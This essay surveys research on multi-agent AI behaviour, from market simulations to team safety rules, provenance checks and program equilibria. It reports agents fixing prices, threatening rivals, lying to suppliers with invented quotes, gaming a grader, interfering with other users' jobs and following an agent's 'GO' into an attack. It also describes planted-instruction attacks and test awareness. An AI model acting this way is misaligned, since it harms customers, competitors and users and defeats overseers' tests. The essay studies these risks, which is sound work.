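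Lee put four sellers in a market where they could not communicate, choosing from the cheapest model of each of four providers. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds. Customers favoured lower prices but did not all go to the cheapest seller, so the thresholds above don't apply exactly. Monopoly rent is the extra profit the sellers could make by acting as a single monopolist, and Lee measured how much of it they captured. Sellers captured 72 to 79 percent in all-Claude and all-Gemini markets, and 24 percent in all-DeepSeek markets. In all-GPT markets they captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where lost sales outweigh the higher profit on each sale.

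Mixing models did not reduce collusion by itself, which suggests that identical reasoning was not the main thing keeping prices high. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest price, made markets more collusive, while adding Claude, which opened lower and lowered its price when its rivals did, made them less collusive.

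Prices can therefore be high even when the models reason differently. But the results don't prove that the models were tacitly coordinating, since a model that starts with a high price and changes it slowly could keep prices up even if the risk of retaliation played no part in its pricing. Gemini's high prices also helped its rivals more than itself. In mixed markets, DeepSeek captured the most rent, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

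### Dishonest listings in a simulated market

Agents may also shop on behalf of customers, and a seller can profit by misleading a buyer's agent. Magentic Marketplace, which Bansal and colleagues built at Microsoft, simulates a market with agents on both sides. A customer's agent searches for businesses, reads their descriptions and writes to some of them. The businesses' agents answer questions and send order proposals, and the customer's agent accepts one by paying. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and the larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

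They scored each purchase by what the customer gained from it:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

Here $P$ is the price paid and $V$ is the value of the customer's request, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items wanted. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, at a restaurant with parking, $V$ is $40. Buying the meal for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off if the restaurant has parking and $18 worse off if it doesn't.

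With honest descriptions, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the software gave them the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search by keyword, and most models did worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

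The researchers then wrote the kinds of descriptions a dishonest business might use.

| Tactic | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Fake credentials | False claims of a Michelin listing and a James Beard award nomination |
| Fake popularity | An invented review and a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers |
| Fear | A warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
| Planted instruction | A fake system message telling agents always to choose this restaurant |
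| Planted emergency | A fake alert that one rival had closed over E. coli and others were under FBI investigation |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most, though the fake emergency had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and fake popularity also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B paid dishonest businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

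### The advantage of answering first

A business could also win without lying if it replied quickly. Every model preferred the first proposal it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Choices were most balanced when GPT-4.1 picked a contractor, but it still accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time.

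Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the dishonest descriptions best, accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. If three acceptable offers of $8, $10 and $12 arrive in random order, an agent that always takes the first pays $10 on average, while one that waits and compares them pays $8. This bias toward first offers would also lead businesses to spend money on faster replies rather than on better food or lower prices.

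The bias may help explain why longer lists of results did harm. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent writing to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer early and accept it.

A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together. Agents might then favour whichever offer appeared at the top, though another test suggests some models might not. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B picked the third-listed restaurant 57.1 percent of the time and the third-listed contractor 66.7 percent.

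### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents in Magentic Marketplace couldn't learn from earlier dealings, so they had no reputations to protect or grudges to settle. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has a longer test. In the single-player version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. It starts with $500 and has to find suppliers and bargain with them by email. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

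Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, much as in Bertrand's market. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, were all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol suggested that none of them sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

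Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day. At the agreed price, each of the three sellers would sell 30 and make

$$30 \times 0.65 = \$19.50$$

If Sol's lower price attracts every customer, it makes

$$90 \times 0.64 = \$57.60$$

until the others respond. The agreement was collusion, but proposing a price floor and then undercutting anyone who accepted it looks like deception as well. Opus 5 was no more reliable a partner, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke truces and fabricated bids from suppliers. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), which would make it difficult for a reputation for breaking agreements to follow a model from one game to the next.

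Some agents used threats to hold a cartel together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that joined a price agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened price wars against agents that charged less than agreed. In one message, it warned that a rival "would bleed out first" and asked the rival to restore its prices. Such retaliation sustains high prices in the repeated game, although here an agent stated the threat openly.

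Models differ in how readily they start cartels. In five Arena games reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

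Fable 5 colluded and also planned to make one of its two competitors dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices, but it still finished behind both.

A model's tendency to collude can change quickly between versions. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it every time.

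### Invented quotes

Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, as did GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This keeps ordinary memory errors out of the count.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what it had paid over months of dealings with a previous distributor, though it had used that distributor for only about three weeks.

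An agent can bargain hard without lying. For example, it can ask for $1.00 without falsely claiming that someone else already charges that price. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests, and it had the highest average score in the single-player game at $15,515, compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

All of this happened in a simulation, and the models often identified it as one. Opus 4.8 justified price coordination partly because the simulation let competitors message each other. Another time, it avoided collusion because it judged that the rules probably forbade it. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization".

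Being aware of the test can also make an agent worse at business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's research paper and suspected that failing suppliers were traps and complaining customers were test questions. The model was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and suppliers that go bankrupt. But it placed only small orders, bargained weakly and ranked twelfth. In a real shop, a model might behave better because its lies would hurt someone, or worse because it no longer suspected that anyone was watching.

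### What a weak bargainer costs its owner

Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If a shop sells a drink for $2, and the weaker negotiator buys it for $1.50 while the stronger one buys it for $0.75, the first agent's owner makes $0.50 per drink and the second's makes $1.25. The first owner would see a normal purchase and might never suspect that a better deal was available.

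Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". These comparisons change only the buyer's model, so they measure what a weaker buyer loses in the same simulated market, but not how much more it would lose if the supplier used a stronger model.

Results can be very uneven when they depend on the models on both sides. In the September Arena games, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, about 30 percent more than Opus 5.5's $8,094. Grok 4.7 finished with $7,930. These differences reflect stocking and pricing as well as bargaining, so they don't directly measure what one agent took from another.

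A more expensive model isn't necessarily a better defence. A year of the single-player game cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, but Sol made more money. GPT-6 Astra cost $810 and made more than either. A user would have to know how a particular model bargains, and can't learn that from its price or general reputation.

### When training against exploitation teaches exploitation

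The gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came from a change in training. Anthropic explains in its system card for Opus 4.8 that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. It then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

Suppose developers train an agent in a market full of cheats and reward it for the money it has at the end. The agent keeps more money if it learns to doubt a supplier's "final offer" or to invent a rival quote. Unless the developers also penalise lying, they reward both habits in the same way. The two habits draw on similar abilities, because an agent that can work out why a supplier made a claim can also work out which claims would persuade the supplier. An agent that has dealt mostly with cheats may also learn that honesty brings it no benefit.

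Adding a second model to penalise bad behaviour may not solve the problem. Anderson argues that agents will learn to lie more subtly if lying still brings in more reward.

The results for Opus 4.8 partly support this explanation. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.8 was easier for others to cheat. But it still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training is too strong for price-fixing.

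But Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once, so the dishonesty may have come from the business training rather than from learning to resist exploitation. The models may also have differed in other ways.

Some of Opus 4.8's poor results probably weren't caused by gullibility. On the highest reasoning setting, it made $2,992, or 27 percent of Opus 4.7's $10,937. On the next setting down, it made $5,787, or 73 percent of Opus 4.7's $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning filled up the model's context, which forced it to condense its history more than twice as often and lose track of the business. The smaller gap is therefore a better, though still rough, estimate of how much removing the training reduced earnings.

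Results from later models suggest that resisting exploitation and exploiting others do not always go together. GPT-6 Astra did very well in a market with dishonest suppliers without telling any lies. Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels but deceived suppliers, so collusion and lying do not always go together either. Fable 5 joined cartels and deceived suppliers but still performed poorly, so an agent can learn to exploit others without becoming good at business.

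Opus 4.7 is good evidence that training of this kind can encourage dishonesty, but not that a model must be dishonest to resist exploitation. To find out which part of the training was responsible, Anthropic could train one copy of a model in business skills, another in resisting adversarial agents, a third in both and a fourth in neither. Comparing how much money each copy lost to scams with how often it lied would show whether copies that resist exploitation better also lie more.

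## Rules and roles for agents that share a workspace

Developers can try to improve how agents treat each other through training, as Anthropic did when it left the business training out of Opus 4.8. They can also set rules for shared workspaces. The agents on OpenAI's July board invented some rules of their own, such as HOLD and VETO, but people designed the rules and roles in this section. The experiments that tested them included no outside attacker.

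### Restrictions that leave every goal within reach

In the early 1990s, computer scientists at Stanford hoped to fill a planned building with about 100 mobile robots, each with a different programmer. Nobody could foresee all the ways the robots might interfere with each other, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little done. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed giving them "social laws" instead. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, none will meet another head-on, so they don't need to negotiate.

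A social law restricts what agents may do. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, call it useful if agents can still achieve their goals under those restrictions. In simplified notation, let $L_i$ be the plans that the law allows agent $i$, and $L_{-i}$ the plans it allows everyone else. The law is useful if, for every agent $i$ and every goal $g$ it may have,

$$\exists\, p \in L_i \ \text{ that reaches } g \text{ whatever the others choose from } L_{-i}$$

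Suppose three agents edit the same file. If two of them open it at once, the one that saves last may wipe out the other's changes. A social law could require an agent to create a lock (a small file with its name on it) before editing, to wait if another lock exists, and to delete its own lock within ten minutes. The law would also let any agent remove an older lock. The agents can no longer edit whenever they like, but if they take turns, none waits more than 20 minutes. Without the time limit, an agent that crashed could keep the others out forever, and the law would no longer be useful. A law that banned editing would prevent every clash, but it wouldn't be useful either.

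A law can also be useful but needlessly strict. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed a fixed route through every square of a grid for robots that couldn't sense each other. The route prevented all collisions, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot might need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square next to it. For robots that could detect others one square away, the researchers designed one-way lanes with first-come priority at junctions, which allowed much shorter routes. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore look for the law with the fewest restrictions.

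The theory assumes that agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational for them to follow. In the file example, an agent in a hurry would gain by ignoring the lock. A useful law must also leave every goal reachable, so no such law could have settled the conflict between the three coding agents, whose server could run only one language. When goals conflict like this, someone needs the authority to decide which goal takes priority.

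### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Agents can need a shared rule even when none of them wants to harm the others. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and only 117 jobs were accepted. Frequent requests may well help an agent when the others make few, but they flood the system when every agent makes them.

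A social law could number the agents and let each send requests only in its own time slot. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests why the numbers have to differ. It tested groups of nine agents that all had the same information. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight jobs with no number in their prompts, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Gemini groups also did best with different numbers. Across all groups, requests for one of the resources were about equally common whether the numbers matched or differed, so the gain came from dividing requests better within each group. Numbers did not help Haiku groups, whose agents chose the same resource in every condition.

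However, Shoham and Tennenholtz considered time slots for robots and noted that each robot would spend most of its time waiting for the others. With 50 agents and one-second slots, an agent could send requests only once every 50 seconds, even if the other 49 had nothing to send. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol themselves, which might avoid some of this waiting. It cautions that success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how readily the model collaborates.

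### When nobody checks the whole

Sometimes agents share a goal but none of them takes responsibility for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on programming tasks. In each team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who shared a workspace but could not message each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The experiment covered five models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

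One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to 1,000 dollars or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

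$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars per patient. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so agents had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

With some models, teams put safety first much less than single agents did. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each alternative caught than the ordinary team did, in percentage points.

| Model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document | Single agent |
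|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 | 4.7 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Teams reliably came close to the single agent's level only when they had both.

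A program that treats everyone catches every case but costs 4,000 dollars per patient, so a higher score isn't always better here. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aimed to match the single agent's choice, which they assumed a well-informed decision-maker would make.

Their second programming task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. The gap between a team and a single agent was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, although it had the largest gap on the sepsis task. The other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below a single agent. On average, the safety lead alone improved the team's score by 1.5 points, the document alone by 5.3, and the two together by 8.5. The agents were supposed to keep misinformation to 5 percent, but the test set had only 45 genuine articles, so any full list of 50 contained at least 10 percent.

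In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious purposes such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command made the team's proposals more ethical than a single agent's, as judged by another Claude model. With most other models, teams without an ethics lead were closer to a single agent in how ethical their proposals were, so there was less to improve.

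### Why chat and mutual critique weren't enough

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who may fail to help in an emergency when others are present. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was missing patients with sepsis, and tried to fix it. It also noted agents that left the problem to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each yes with a quotation from the transcript.

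The single agents caught 24.1 points more cases than the teams on average. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and fixing, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours accounted for

$$\frac{24.1 - 3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

of it. They accounted for only 6 percent of the document's benefit. The document probably made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program without making them check the whole.

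The 84 percent does not prove cause and effect, because the researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16 percent of the gap, and even that could have been chance. Teams on that task rarely noticed any harm, so there was little for the analysis to detect. The explanation is much stronger for the sepsis task.

More communication was not enough, partly because nobody had to run the finished program. In the group chat, coders could ask how their parts connected and raise problems. Reviewers could reject a colleague's part, but even those told to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the safety gap. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably close it either. Each of the eight coders could easily leave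 a shared duty to the other seven, and a reporting rule only helps once someone notices a problem.

It is often sensible for an agent to keep to its assigned role, since one that rewrote other agents' files whenever it disagreed would cause other problems. The safety lead allowed one agent to do this for a specific purpose. Job titles alone may have little effect. When Anthropic's agents built a fantasy game, prescribing the teams or making one agent chief executive hardly changed the results.

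### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those teams had the same instructions from the same people, but in the four settings that Paliskara and colleagues tested, each agent served a different user. The table shows how far these teams fell behind a single agent serving all the users, even when their agents could communicate. Results for Claude Opus 5 come first, followed by those for Claude Sonnet 5.

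| What the users shared | What the score measures | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for running AI models (4–16 researchers) | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release (4 developers) | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar (17–52 callers) | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
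| Group meal or trip (4–16 people) | Orders that honoured one user's explicit request | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

With the computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share that acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents also killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an operator who looked only at total output might reward it.

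Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. With four or eight users, teams whose lead was told to rank jobs by value even beat the single agent. Once Opus 5 agents in the merge queue knew the release manager's priorities, they did about as well without a lead as with one.

More communication didn't always help here either. In the clinic scenarios run both with and without messaging, Opus 5 agents booked 81 percent of urgent patients successfully when they couldn't message each other, compared with 70 percent when they could. Agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

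Using a single agent for everyone is simplest where possible, but people who order dinner together may not want to give one agent their medical details. That agent would also be a tempting target, because one planted instruction could affect every user. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents that meet in a public workspace may have neither a common operator nor a lead.

### Written rules and enforced limits

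Paliskara and colleagues tested written and enforced rules on group meals and trips. They first put house rules in each agent's prompt. For meals, one rule was not to remove or swap another person's items unless that person's agent agreed by message. With the house rules, the share of orders that honoured the request rose from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5, still well below the single agent's share.

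Edits to other people's items that went against the request fell by a quarter with Opus 5 and by more than half with Sonnet 5. But over 90 percent of the remaining edits still came before any message from the other person's agent, so the agents often didn't follow the rule they had been given.

In nearly every completed order, the request had reached the mailbox of the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not read it yet. The researchers then had the software block checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed orders with this limit, 73 percent succeeded with Opus 5 and 62 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 percent when they simply tried again. Allowing only a lead to check out did no better than trying again, presumably because a lead with unread messages makes the same mistake.

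The blocked checkout can ensure that an agent has read a message, but not that the agent acts on it. A stricter version let agents attach notes to each person's items and required each person's agent to confirm them. It rescued 79 and 72 percent, but one unresponsive agent could delay everyone's dinner.

Written rules worked much better in the clinic. The researchers told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. Both teams then outperformed the single agent, although it apparently did not get the same instructions. The clinic rules specified the right choice where agents had been choosing wrongly. It may be harder to get an agent to stop and wait for an answer, as the rule about other people's items required.

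### A thousand agents and one database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that combined assigned roles with enforced limits. A team of 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days, with a researcher directing it and a platform built for such work. The larger team had no such researcher or platform, but it received 47 proved results from the earlier project.

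The prompt made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The lead divided up the work, and helpers were to ask it when a task was unclear. The agents could decide everything else about how to organise themselves. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The database could handle entries from all 1,000 agents at once, which matters when two of them try to claim the same task.

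Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. All its requests to the database and the code repository passed through a gateway outside the sandbox. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Separate machines also kept the agents from exhausting shared computing resources. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

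Anthropic calls this a toy experiment, and it had no comparison run to show how much each measure contributed. The task was also unusually easy to police, since a program checked every proof and the agents had no reason to compete. A safety lead on the sepsis task had no such program to check whether the balance between lives and cost was right. The sandboxes would not have stopped one agent from misleading another through the database. That was the only place where all the agents could read each other's notes, so it would have been the obvious place for a false belief to spread.

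### When cooperation makes agents easier to recruit

Developers could also train agents to cooperate and follow rules. Agents would then keep these habits in places where nobody has set any rules, such as an old wiki. The main objection is that an agent trained to cooperate may also cooperate with the wrong agents. Anderson argues that large-scale collusion becomes more likely if agents readily give up their own task for a group's. OpenAI's suspicion about its own subagent training fits this argument, though OpenAI has published no test of it.

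Changing the reward may only replace one problem with another. Anderson expects agents with tight limits on message length to develop terse messages that people find harder to monitor. If developers reward each agent for its own contribution instead, agents may exaggerate their work or hide it so that others can't copy it.

The objection applies more to deference than to rules. A robot can follow a rule to keep to the right without obeying any other robot. On the July board, an agent that had decided not to harm real infrastructure went ahead when another posted "GO". An agent trained to treat outside systems as off limits, whatever its peers say, would have had a reason to refuse. It could still cooperate on the work without accepting new permissions from other agents, though nobody seems to have tested how well training can teach an agent to do one without the other.

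Someone can manipulate agents that follow rules by planting a false one. The agent Ash, for example, followed a doctored "constitution". Having a safety lead creates a similar risk, since an impostor could ask for changes to any file. Controlling who can edit the rules and giving the lead's powers to a particular account, so that claiming the title is not enough, can limit these risks.

Agents also need a way to object. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures with instructions not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. In the end, 14 percent of the agents cheated and a quarter reported the cheating. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), agents that tried to counter the cheating lacked the tools to stop it. They still did better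 than the agents on the July board, none of which is known to have warned a human.

Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, also discusses whistleblowing and "civic reminders". A reminder is more text in an agent's context, so agents may ignore it as they did the house rules about other people's food. Krishnan thinks OpenAI's normal safeguards would mostly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but says this leaves open whether the agents would still have wanted to carry it out. If they would have, the same agents could be dangerous again wherever an operator left the safeguards out, as OpenAI did for its hacking test.

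## Checking that agents keep to a rule

Checking whether agents follow a rule means finding out who wrote a message, which sources the message drew on, whether the agent had permission for what it did, and whether it will follow the rule in conditions nobody has tested. Ordinary security software can help with the first three, because each concerns a particular text or action. The last is much harder to establish because it concerns what an agent would do in the future.

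### Three checks on one note

In the earlier example, agent A saves a market summary in a company drive and agent B uses it for its slides. Suppose the summary gives quarterly sales of $4.2 million. To sign it, A's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with A's secret key, as agents did on OpenAI's July board. B's software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. The check fails if someone has changed 4.2 to 5.2 in the meantime.

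A valid signature proves that someone in control of A's key signed this exact text, but it is no evidence that the sales figure is right or that A meant well. If A had copied the figure from a poisoned webpage, the signature would still be valid. The comment that started Google's Gemini agent did come from adk-bot, so a signature would only have made it look more trustworthy.

Provenance is a record of who wrote a text and which sources it draws on. The software can attach a set of labels to every document and pass them on to whatever an agent makes from it. If an agent produces $y$ from the documents $x_1$ to $x_n$, then

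$$L(y) = L(x_1) \cup L(x_2) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n)$$

where $L$ is a document's set of labels. If A read the sales database and an outside webpage, its note carries both labels, and so do B's slides. B's software can then treat the figure with more caution than one from the database alone.

In ordinary programs, software can trace this influence quite precisely. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) checked whether programs used their opponents' code by marking that code as "tainted" and following it through each program's variables, function calls and conditions. A language model's output can't be traced this way. The cautious solution is to assume that everything in the model's context influenced everything it wrote, but then nearly every document soon carries the label "outside webpage", and the label no longer separates risky documents from harmless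 ones. Zha and Wang's worm defence has much the same drawback.

When B tries to email the slides, software outside the model can check whether B has permission. The software looks up whom B is working for, where the email is going and which labels the slides have. A rule might allow material from the sales database to go only to company addresses. If B follows a planted instruction to send the slides elsewhere, the software blocks the email regardless of B's reasons.

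This check covers only the actions that someone thought to restrict. B could still put a false figure in the slides, because making slides is its job. Google's triage agent was also allowed to post the comment that started the Gemini agent. To stop that attack, the permission check would also have needed provenance, to trace the request back to the stranger behind it.

Strict checks can also delay honest work, as with the group meals that every person's agent had to confirm.

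### Programs that read each other

If agents could inspect each other's full decision procedures, they could check in advance whether the others would keep to a norm. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium".

In one example of the prisoner's dilemma, two players play a single round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses a move.

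The simplest program that can sustain cooperation is CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once. Mutual defection is also stable, so letting the programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

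CliqueBot is fragile because it only compares code. If two programmers write the same rule but one adds a blank line or renames a variable, their programs defect against each other.

One fix is to have programs look for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studied a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, up to a maximum proof length, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

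When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, it seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that this circularity doesn't prevent cooperation. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot" meets this condition because a short enough proof of it would cause both copies to cooperate. If the limit on proof length is large enough, both copies find such a proof and cooperate.

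CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that when CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't cooperate while its opponent defects. Much therefore depends on what an agent does when a check finds nothing. Here the program that cooperates by default loses to the one that demands proof, although neither contains an instruction to exploit anyone.

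Another fix uses simulation instead of proof. The program in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates without simulating with a small probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs may simulate each other several levels deep, but eventually one cooperates without simulating and the chain ends. This takes an average of $1/\epsilon$ steps, or 20 if $\epsilon$ is 0.05. At that value, a program that always defects gets cooperation only 5 percent of the time and earns an average of $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$, compared with the 2 it could have earned by cooperating.

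With three players, each simulation has to simulate two others, so it starts an average of 1.9 new ones and the number of simulations can grow without end. Reading code has also been difficult in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code. The programs that tried to analyse it performed so poorly that the top three finishers were all ones that ignored it and played at random.

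### Why weights and a prompt are not enough

In principle, agents could compare their prompts and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as CliqueBot compares code. But CliqueBot's code fully determines its move, while an agent's next step also depends on the rest of its context and often on random sampling. Two agents with identical weights and prompts may act differently because one has read a poisoned note. No one knows how to turn billions of weights into a proof that a model will cooperate. Each agent would also need evidence that the weights it inspected are the ones the other agent is running.

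Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of incomplete information. If each player can replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent, the opponent can't tell cooperation from defection, so it can't reward one or punish the other. The stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are then exactly those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

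An agent tested from the outside can behave well on every test and still behave differently on other inputs. Such tests therefore deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell a real situation from a test, which is a serious limitation for models that often suspect they are in a simulation.

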